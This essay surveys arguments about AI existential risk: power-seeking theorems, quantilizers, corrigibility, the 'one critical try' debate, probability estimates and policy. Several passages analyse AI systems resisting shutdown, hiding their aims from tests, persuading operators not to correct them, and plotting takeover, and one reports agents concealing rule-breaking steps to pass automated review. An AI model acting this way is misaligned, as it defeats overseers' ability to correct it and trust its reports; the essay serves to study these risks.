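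Part of his evidence is weak. He told GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. Like GPT-4's answers to ethical questions, this reply is evidence of what the model understands, not of what a system would do if it could carry out the plan.

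Thorstad is more persuasive about a theorem that Turner and colleagues published in 2021. In a simplified version, an agent can either shut down, which leaves it in one state permanently, or enter a room where it can settle in any of three states. If we assign four different values to the four states in every possible order, the best state is in the room in three-quarters of cases, so most assignments favour staying on. Turner and colleagues prove a general result of this kind and conjecture that optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

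We can replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states where the agent counts sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland has 100 states, about 97% of the shuffles favour going there, so the same reasoning implies that developers could make most agents harmless by telling them about Dreamland. If a defender replies that an intelligent agent would see that the sheep-counting states are all much the same, then the number of states was never a good guide to what the agent would value. As with the counting arguments about training, the result depends on how we divide up the possibilities, and training might not easily have produced the shuffled values.

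Thorstad shows that the theorem doesn't establish premise 5, and that small errors need not lead to a bid for power. Of the five factors, he expects a capable system's inhibitions and its satisfaction with a world run by people to be high. This expectation is an empirical claim about training, and experiments such as those on insecure code show that narrow training can weaken a model's inhibitions across many subjects.

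### Quantilizers

Developers might also avoid extreme optimisation by building a system that doesn't look for the best plan. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) announced one such proposal, by Jessica Taylor. To illustrate the danger, it describes a system that tries to make money on the stock market and gives no weight to whether it causes a crash. Taylor's alternative, the quantilizer, starts with a range of mostly safe plans, such as those human experts might propose. It ranks them by its own values and picks at random from the top fraction $q$.

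Suppose human traders are equally likely to propose any of 1,000 plans, and plan number $n$ earns £$n$. Plan 1,000 earns the most because it crashes the market. A maximiser always chooses it. A quantilizer with $q$ set to 10% chooses at random from the best 100, so it causes a crash 1% of the time. It earns about £950 on average, compared with £500 for copying a random trader. In general,

$$P_{\text{quantilizer}}(\text{crash})\ \le\ \frac{P_{\text{traders}}(\text{crash})}{q}$$

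This limit is attractive because it holds however wrong the system's values are. *Explained simply quantilizers* points out that developers can adjust the percentage to suit their tolerance for risk, though a setting that makes the system more effective also makes it more dangerous.

But hard tasks need a very small $q$. If only one proposal in a trillion would solve a problem, $q$ has to be about one in a trillion. Under the formula, a disaster that was equally rare among the experts' plans could then become certain. Risks also add up over time. A quantilizer that makes 100 independent choices, each with a 1% chance of a crash, has a 63% chance of causing at least one crash.

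*What is the basis for a belief in power-seeking?* raises the related worry that a "lazy" AI might reach its goal by building another AI that isn't lazy. A quantilizer that starts from stock traders' plans would seldom do this, because traders seldom propose it, but one that starts from AI researchers' plans might do it often.

### Corrigibility

A corrigible system can optimise hard, as long as people can stop it. Turner credits Steven Byrnes with observing that a system that respected people's wish to stay in control would presumably ask before doing anything drastic. People would continue to steer the future through the system, so the harm from an error in its other values would be limited to what the system did before somebody noticed.

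Yudkowsky objects that corrigibility conflicts with almost any other goal. Suppose a system values its work at 10 points a day, and its developers want to switch it off for a day. It has a reason to prevent this, even if they offer it 9 points for the lost day. If they offer 11, it has a reason to get itself switched off. Only an offer of exactly 10 leaves it indifferent, and that figure changes whenever the value it expects from its work changes. A system that values deference for its own sake would avoid this problem, but its concept of deference could also be slightly wrong. For instance, it might obey any correction it receives but persuade its operators not to issue any.

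Corrigibility also gives the system's power to whoever controls it. If small differences in values are as dangerous as the argument for fragility implies, the future would depend on whether that person or group was willing to share power.

### One critical try, or many chances to learn

Developers can check whether a weak system accepts correction, but the most important check comes when a system is strong enough to refuse. Yudkowsky and Soares regard this as the central difficulty of alignment. Much of the dispute about it took place in the discussion of *A non review of if anyone builds it everyone dies* (2025) by Boaz Barak, who works on alignment at OpenAI.

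Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers can learn from failures and try again only until an AI system could kill everyone or resist repair. By then, their methods must already work. In material from their book's website, they imagine making a colleague called Bob the mock dictator of a town to find out whether he would be a safe dictator of the whole country. Bob may behave well in the town because its residents can still beat him up and deny him the job. Researchers could try to test an AI system by convincing it that it has a real chance to seize power, but they would be relying on an untested theory of how its mind works and how that mind would change as it became superintelligent.

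Barak expects a long series of Bobs, with one doing an intern's work, a later one managing a team, and another perhaps running a town. For disaster to arrive without warning, every one of them would have to hide its aims perfectly, and current systems do nothing perfectly. Each would also have to leave the power it already had unused so that a successor could take over the world. With many companies running many copies, he expects some to slip. He therefore predicts visible failures of increasing size, but he doesn't conclude that all will be well, because people could have many chances to get AI safety right and waste them all.

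Several replies accept that progress will be gradual. In one, a system's estimate of its chance of taking over successfully rises by one percentage point a day, and it acts once the estimate reaches 23%. Its developers see nothing wrong for 22 days. If they could trick it into overestimating its chances by five points, it would act on day 18, and they would learn something but run an 18% risk of losing everything. Barak answered that this assumes a single system that cares only about taking over, and that if there were many copies, some would probably get caught.

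Another reply is based on the assumption that systems can reliably hide their aims at a much lower level of ability than they need to take over. If so, researchers could study only systems that hide their aims badly, but their methods would have to work on systems that hide them well. One of Barak's co-authors on a study of scheming warned that observed misbehaviour could fall to zero as models got better at recognising tests, and that this would look like progress.

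Gradual progress can also be too fast to learn from. One participant didn't expect any system to be caught taking over its developer's data centre before another system took over permanently. The attack on Hugging Face was the kind of visible failure Barak predicted, but the agents involved seemed to be after a test's scorer, so we can learn little from them about a system that waits until it can win.

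This dispute is partly independent of fragility. If value is fragile, a small error in a weak system's values could become ruinous in a strong one, even if developers' methods work equally well on both. The worry about a single try is that the methods may work less well on the strong system, because developers arrived at them by testing and patching and can't continue that on a system that resists. A reader of *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking* similarly argued that even if developers could in principle give a system safe motives, they might not manage it the first time they build one that is both motivated to take over and likely to succeed.

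We can't judge how likely the methods are to fail just from knowing that the situations before and after differ. One commenter observed that a machine built in America usually works in Australia. We also need to know whether the differences affect the methods, and whether each generation of systems is safer than the last. If each of 20 generations had a 2% chance of causing an irreversible disaster, the total risk would be about 33%. If the chance started at 2% and halved with each generation, the total would stay below 4%.

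AI systems might speed up the repairs. *Automated alignment researchers* (2026) describes AI agents that looked for ways to reduce ten known alignment failures. The researchers caution that their finding doesn't directly apply to overall alignment, since they measured only those ten. They monitored 1,601 of the agents' runs and excluded the 2.4% in which they detected cheating. In some of these, an agent had concealed a rule-breaking step so that its method would pass an automated review. The 2.4% doesn't include any cheating the researchers missed.

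## Putting the steps together into an estimate of risk

To estimate the risk from the five premises, someone has to judge how likely each one is if the earlier ones are true, then multiply those probabilities. A three-step calculation, with all its inputs invented, is enough to show how much the estimate depends on value fragility.

Suppose there is a probability of 0.8 that a powerful system's values differ from human values in some way that matters. If they do, there is a probability of 0.3 that the system gains decisive power, meaning that nobody can stop or correct it. If both happen, the probability that the future loses most of its value is 0.95 if value is fragile and 0.3 if it isn't. The overall risk in the two cases is

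$$0.8\times 0.3\times 0.95\approx 0.23 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.8\times 0.3\times 0.3\approx 0.07$$

Someone who rejects fragility therefore gets about a third of the risk if they keep the other estimates, but they should probably lower at least one of those too. If slightly different values can coexist, a system might get most of what it wants in a future run by people, which weakens its motive to seize power (one of Carlsmith's five factors). If this reduces the 0.3 for decisive power to 0.1, the risk falls to about 0.02, a tenth of the original figure.

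The estimate also depends on which event it measures. If value isn't fragile but the chance of decisive power stays at 0.3, the probability of a takeover is 0.24, while the probability that the future loses most of its value is 0.07. Neither figure is the probability of extinction, since a system could take over and leave people alive.

### Errors in combining premises

Someone who thinks value is as likely to be fragile as not should average the risks in the two cases, 0.228 and 0.024, which gives about 0.13. If they instead average the inputs first, they get a 0.2 chance of decisive power and a 0.625 chance of loss, and the estimate falls to 0.10. Averaging the inputs gives a lower figure because it treats the two steps as independent, when takeover is most likely in the same cases where it does the most damage.

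The error grows if several steps depend on the same unknown. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy. Developers fail to instil the right goals with probability 0.9 if it is hard and 0.1 if it is easy, and they fail to correct the mistake with the same probabilities. Each failure has an average probability of 0.5, so multiplying the averages gives 0.25. But the probability of both failures is 0.81 in the hard case and 0.01 in the easy one, so the average is 0.41.

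In August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, in an article about six stages at which he might fail. Trump won it the next year. Yudkowsky, in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, uses the article to show what can go wrong when people split an event into stages. His main objection, which Jeff Kaufman (2016) quotes in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, is that the probability for each stage has to assume that Trump got through all the earlier ones. If he had just won a series of primaries, for example, that would be good reason to raise the estimate of his chances in the next one.

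Splitting an argument into many steps can make the final estimate too low, because people are reluctant to call anything very likely. Five steps at 90% each give 59%, ten give 35% and twenty give 12%. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* points out that high probabilities can be correct. In late March 2016, prediction markets gave Trump about a 75% chance of winning the Republican nomination, which implied roughly an 80% chance of winning enough delegates and a 90% chance of then getting through the convention. A forecaster who refused to go that high on any step could make almost any event look improbable by adding steps.

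Both problems could affect the estimate that Bentham's Bulldog gave when reviewing Yudkowsky and Soares's book. He put the chance that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone at 2.6%, by multiplying five probabilities:

- 0.9 that people build superintelligent agents
- 0.3 that ordinary training doesn't align them well enough
- 0.3 that better methods don't either
- 0.4 that no near miss leads people to shut the technology down
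- 0.8 that the AI is then able to kill or disempower everyone

He says each figure assumes the other safeguards have failed. But he gives better methods the same 70% chance of success as ordinary training, even though the failure of ordinary training would be evidence that alignment is hard. If that evidence halved the chance for better methods to 35%, the total would rise to 5.6%. He might have good reasons for keeping it at 70%, such as help from AI systems in doing the research, but the total is sensitive to this figure.

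Changing the method can affect an estimate of risk more than any new evidence. *My P(doom) is 17.42%* revises an estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe ("p(doom)" in slang). The estimate is based on 11 claims and had been 3.38% about a year earlier. The author became somewhat more worried about some of the claims, but most of the increase came from deciding that an adjustment in the original calculation was "completely wrong". Because correcting the method changed the estimate so much, its decimal places mean very little.

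How a forecaster summarises uncertainty also matters. In *Dissolving AI Risk*, Bates calculates a best estimate of 1.6% for a catastrophe from out-of-control AI, but prefers to emphasise that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is under 3%. Suppose we could be in any of ten equally likely worlds, and the risk is 0.1% in nine of them and 50% in the tenth. We would probably be in a low-risk world, but the overall chance of catastrophe would still be about 5%. Someone who has to act before learning which world they are in should use the 5% figure.

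*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* warns of the opposite mistake, in which people overestimate a risk by listing many ways for things to go wrong. Ten independent routes to disaster, each with a 5% chance, give a total risk of about 40%. But if all ten require the same misaligned system, and that system has only a 5% chance of existing, the total can't exceed 5%.

### Published numbers and the events they describe

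Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10% to 20%. He also told CNN that anyone who gives such a figure is "really just making a wild guess", according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). Published figures are still useful as a summary of someone's views, as long as the reader knows what event they refer to.

Yudkowsky's best-known number is the 99.5% chance he gave that AI would kill Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, when the two first met, according to Roose's profile, reprinted in DT Next's *DoomsdAI*. His book with Soares makes a conditional claim, quoted in Kraus's *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (2025), that everyone on Earth will die if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding. Someone certain of this claim would put the risk from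 superintelligence at only 50% if they thought there was an even chance that governments would prevent anyone from building it that way. Soares made an unconditional comparison in RNZ's *Could AI end up killing us?* (2025), where he called it a good bet that a child born that day was more likely to die from AI than to finish high school.

Carlsmith's latest estimate is vaguer but covers more. In November 2025, as he left the funder Open Philanthropy for Anthropic, he wrote in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that AI had a "double-digit" probability of destroying humanity's entire future. His main reason for this estimate is that nobody has an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely. The most promising plan he knows is to hope that the problem is easy, or to have weaker AI systems solve it quickly. People would have little experience with those systems and would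 struggle to check their work, and they could not learn by trial and error from the failures that matter most.

In 2025, MacAskill put existential risk from AI at 1% to 10%, depending on the exact definition. He is less worried than Carlsmith partly because he thinks developers can test and shape AI systems in ways evolution could not shape people. He also doubts that anyone can be confident that all the safety work people might do, including with AI assistance, will not be enough. But he expects people to waste much of the future's potential even if alignment succeeds, so his probability that the future loses most of its value could be much higher than his probability of AI takeover.

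The most widely discussed estimate from inside an AI laboratory came in September 2026 from Evan Hubinger, who helped to introduce the term "inner alignment" and now leads Anthropic's alignment science team. Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic with a post accusing AI companies of "gambling with our lives", and Hubinger replied that Coxon was right. Fortune (2026) reports that Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence. ZMINA's *Anthropic researcher puts risk of AI wiping out humanity at over 10%* (2026) adds that he considers the risk from existing models low but worries that AI will soon start to improve itself.

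Hubinger's figure depends on timing as well as on the difficulty of alignment. A 10% risk within a decade could come from a 20% chance of superintelligence in that time and a 50% chance that it kills everyone, or from an 80% chance of superintelligence and a 12.5% chance that it kills everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares would object to both the 50% and the 12.5%, but they say little about when superintelligence will arrive.

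His colleague Samuel Marks, who co-wrote the paper on the persona model, also backed Coxon, but described the event as human extinction "or similarly bad outcomes" (quoted in Newport's *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*). Paul Christiano, who took a safety role at OpenAI that week, expects people to lose control permanently if they build superintelligence without more robust alignment, in which case "most people could die" (quoted in Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, 2026).

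### "AI is easy to control"

Belrose and Pope gave a much lower estimate in their 2023 essay "AI is easy to control", putting the risk that AI causes human extinction at about 1%. Belrose later explained that this figure excludes deliberate misuse. Byrnes quotes and answers their main arguments in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*.

Belrose and Pope begin by comparing AI training to raising children. Parents cannot see or edit the connections in a child's brain, so they rely on example, reward and punishment. Yet most children grow up reasonably kind and share most of their culture's values. AI developers can read every weight in a network, and training adjusts those weights directly to change behaviour, so Belrose and Pope expect developers to have more success than parents.

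They also argue that training would tend to remove a secret plan to kill people, because the plan would take up part of the network that the training algorithm could use to improve the system's performance. Finally, developers can run the same experiment many times, resetting the system's memory each time so that it cannot adapt to being tested.

*Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* replies that having a network's weights is very different from understanding them, and that research on understanding them is slow. Byrnes points out that a person can keep a secret desire for years while thinking millions of other thoughts, so learning does not always erase a motive that the learner doesn't act on. He suspects this is because the brain edits desires with a cruder method than the one used to train networks. If he is right, this objection is weaker for today's language models than for a system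 that learns more like people do.

Much of their disagreement is about what kind of AI will become powerful. Byrnes expects systems that keep learning while they work. Reading something new could change such a system, so the results of yesterday's experiment might not apply to it today. For systems trained like current language models, he finds many of the essay's optimistic arguments plausible, but he often finds pessimistic arguments plausible too.

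Byrnes thinks 1% is too low even if alignment has an easy technical solution, because some people won't use it. Some will want an AI determined to make money or win a war, and others will object on ethical grounds to making AI subservient. Belrose answered that good people have kept bad ones more or less under control for millennia, and that well-behaved AI systems should be able to do the same to rogue ones. This is an argument against premise 5, so the 1% estimate depends both on confidence in training and on defenders keeping rogue AI systems under control when AI is far more capable than people. Human history offers little evidence about whether they would.

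| Who | Date | Stated probability | Event | Main premise behind it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Reported in 2025 | 99.5% | AI kills Kevin Roose | Nobody will align superintelligence in time |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | 2025 | Near-certainty, without a percentage | Everyone dies, if anyone builds superintelligence by anything like current methods | Training gives alien goals, and developers get no second try |
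| Carlsmith | November 2025 | At least 10% | AI destroys humanity's entire future | No adequate plan exists for making superintelligence safe |
| MacAskill | 2025 | 1–10% | Existential catastrophe from AI, loosely defined | Developers can test systems widely, and many measures can each help |
| Hubinger | September 2026 | Over 10% | AI kills all humans within ten years | AI may soon improve itself, and no plan exists for aligning the result |
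| Belrose and Pope | 2023 | About 1% | AI causes human extinction, leaving out misuse | Developers can inspect and directly adjust what a network learns |

### From probabilities to recommendations

In the invented calculation, halving any one of the three inputs halves the risk. The total alone is therefore not enough to decide whether to work on the system's values, on its chances of gaining power, or on making the outcome less bad if it does. That decision also depends on which inputs people can change, and how much effort and money each change would take.

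Yudkowsky and Soares want to halt development through an international treaty under which governments would monitor most high-performance AI chips and shut down any research that could lead to superintelligence. This follows naturally from their premises. If the chance of death is 99% once somebody builds superintelligence, a research breakthrough that reduces it to 95% is hardly worth waiting for, whereas preventing anyone from building it removes the risk. Kraus replies that they have not established how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned system would succeed in taking over, or what will happen before anyone builds one. If there is no sharp break between systems that are safe to study and systems that can kill everyone, repeated improvements to safety methods could be very valuable.

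Carlsmith wants to slow AI development so that safety research has time to catch up. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, written after he joined Anthropic, he argues that people should at least build the ability to slow down in case they need it. A company with a lead over its rivals could use that lead for safety work, and governments could require companies to prove that a system is safe before they go further. He is more hopeful about rules within one country than about agreements between countries. He warns that international restraint could concentrate power or give authoritarian states an advantage, and he doesn't want researchers to abandon technical work to campaign for restraint.

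He uses made-up probabilities to explain why countries might agree to slow down. If a country builds superintelligence first, the chance of extinction is 50%. If its rival does, the chance is 60%. If neither rushes, it is 10%. To compare the options, we can also assume that the country values a future it leads at 1, one its rival leads at 0.5, a shared one at 0.75 and extinction at 0. We can assume, too, that the country builds superintelligence first whenever it rushes.

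| | The rival rushes | The rival goes slowly |
|---|---|---|
| The country rushes | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| The country goes slowly | 0.20 | 0.68 |

The country should do what it expects its rival to do, whether that is rushing or going slowly, so trust can be enough to keep both of them slow. But a government that thinks rushing carries only a 1% risk of extinction would value rushing at 0.99 and do it whatever its rival did. Disagreement about the risk can therefore prevent an agreement that would benefit everyone if the higher estimate is right.

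Belrose and Pope's position gives the least reason to restrain development. If methods like today's can control AI, the natural priority is to improve them with better training data, more tests and better tools for inspecting networks. If Byrnes's objection is right, even perfect methods would not be enough, because someone would still have to get careless developers to use them.

People with similar estimates of the risk can still disagree about what to do. Coxon resigned from Anthropic, while Hubinger agreed with him about the danger and stayed, saying that the company was trying its best. Carlsmith thinks that in a wiser world nobody would allow any company, including his employer, Anthropic, to develop superintelligence with present knowledge. He still thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm, and he doesn't want it to shut down alone while less careful companies carry on. One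 commenter read his post as a complete case against taking the job, and thought he should be working towards an international treaty instead. The commenter was objecting to his choice to work inside one of the companies rather than oppose them from outside, and didn't dispute his estimate of the risk.

The ranges given by MacAskill and Carlsmith meet at about 10%, but the two have different priorities for the next few years. MacAskill favours many measures at once, including ways to slow the period when AI systems start to automate AI research. He is nearly undecided about the present pace, but leans towards thinking that going somewhat faster now would be mildly good, because a shortage of computing power would then limit how fast AI could improve itself and society would notice the danger earlier. Carlsmith puts more weight on being able to slow down before anyone builds superintelligence.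 *An AI slowdown is better than a pause*, written after alignment failures at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026, argues that slowing progress is more sensible than halting it.
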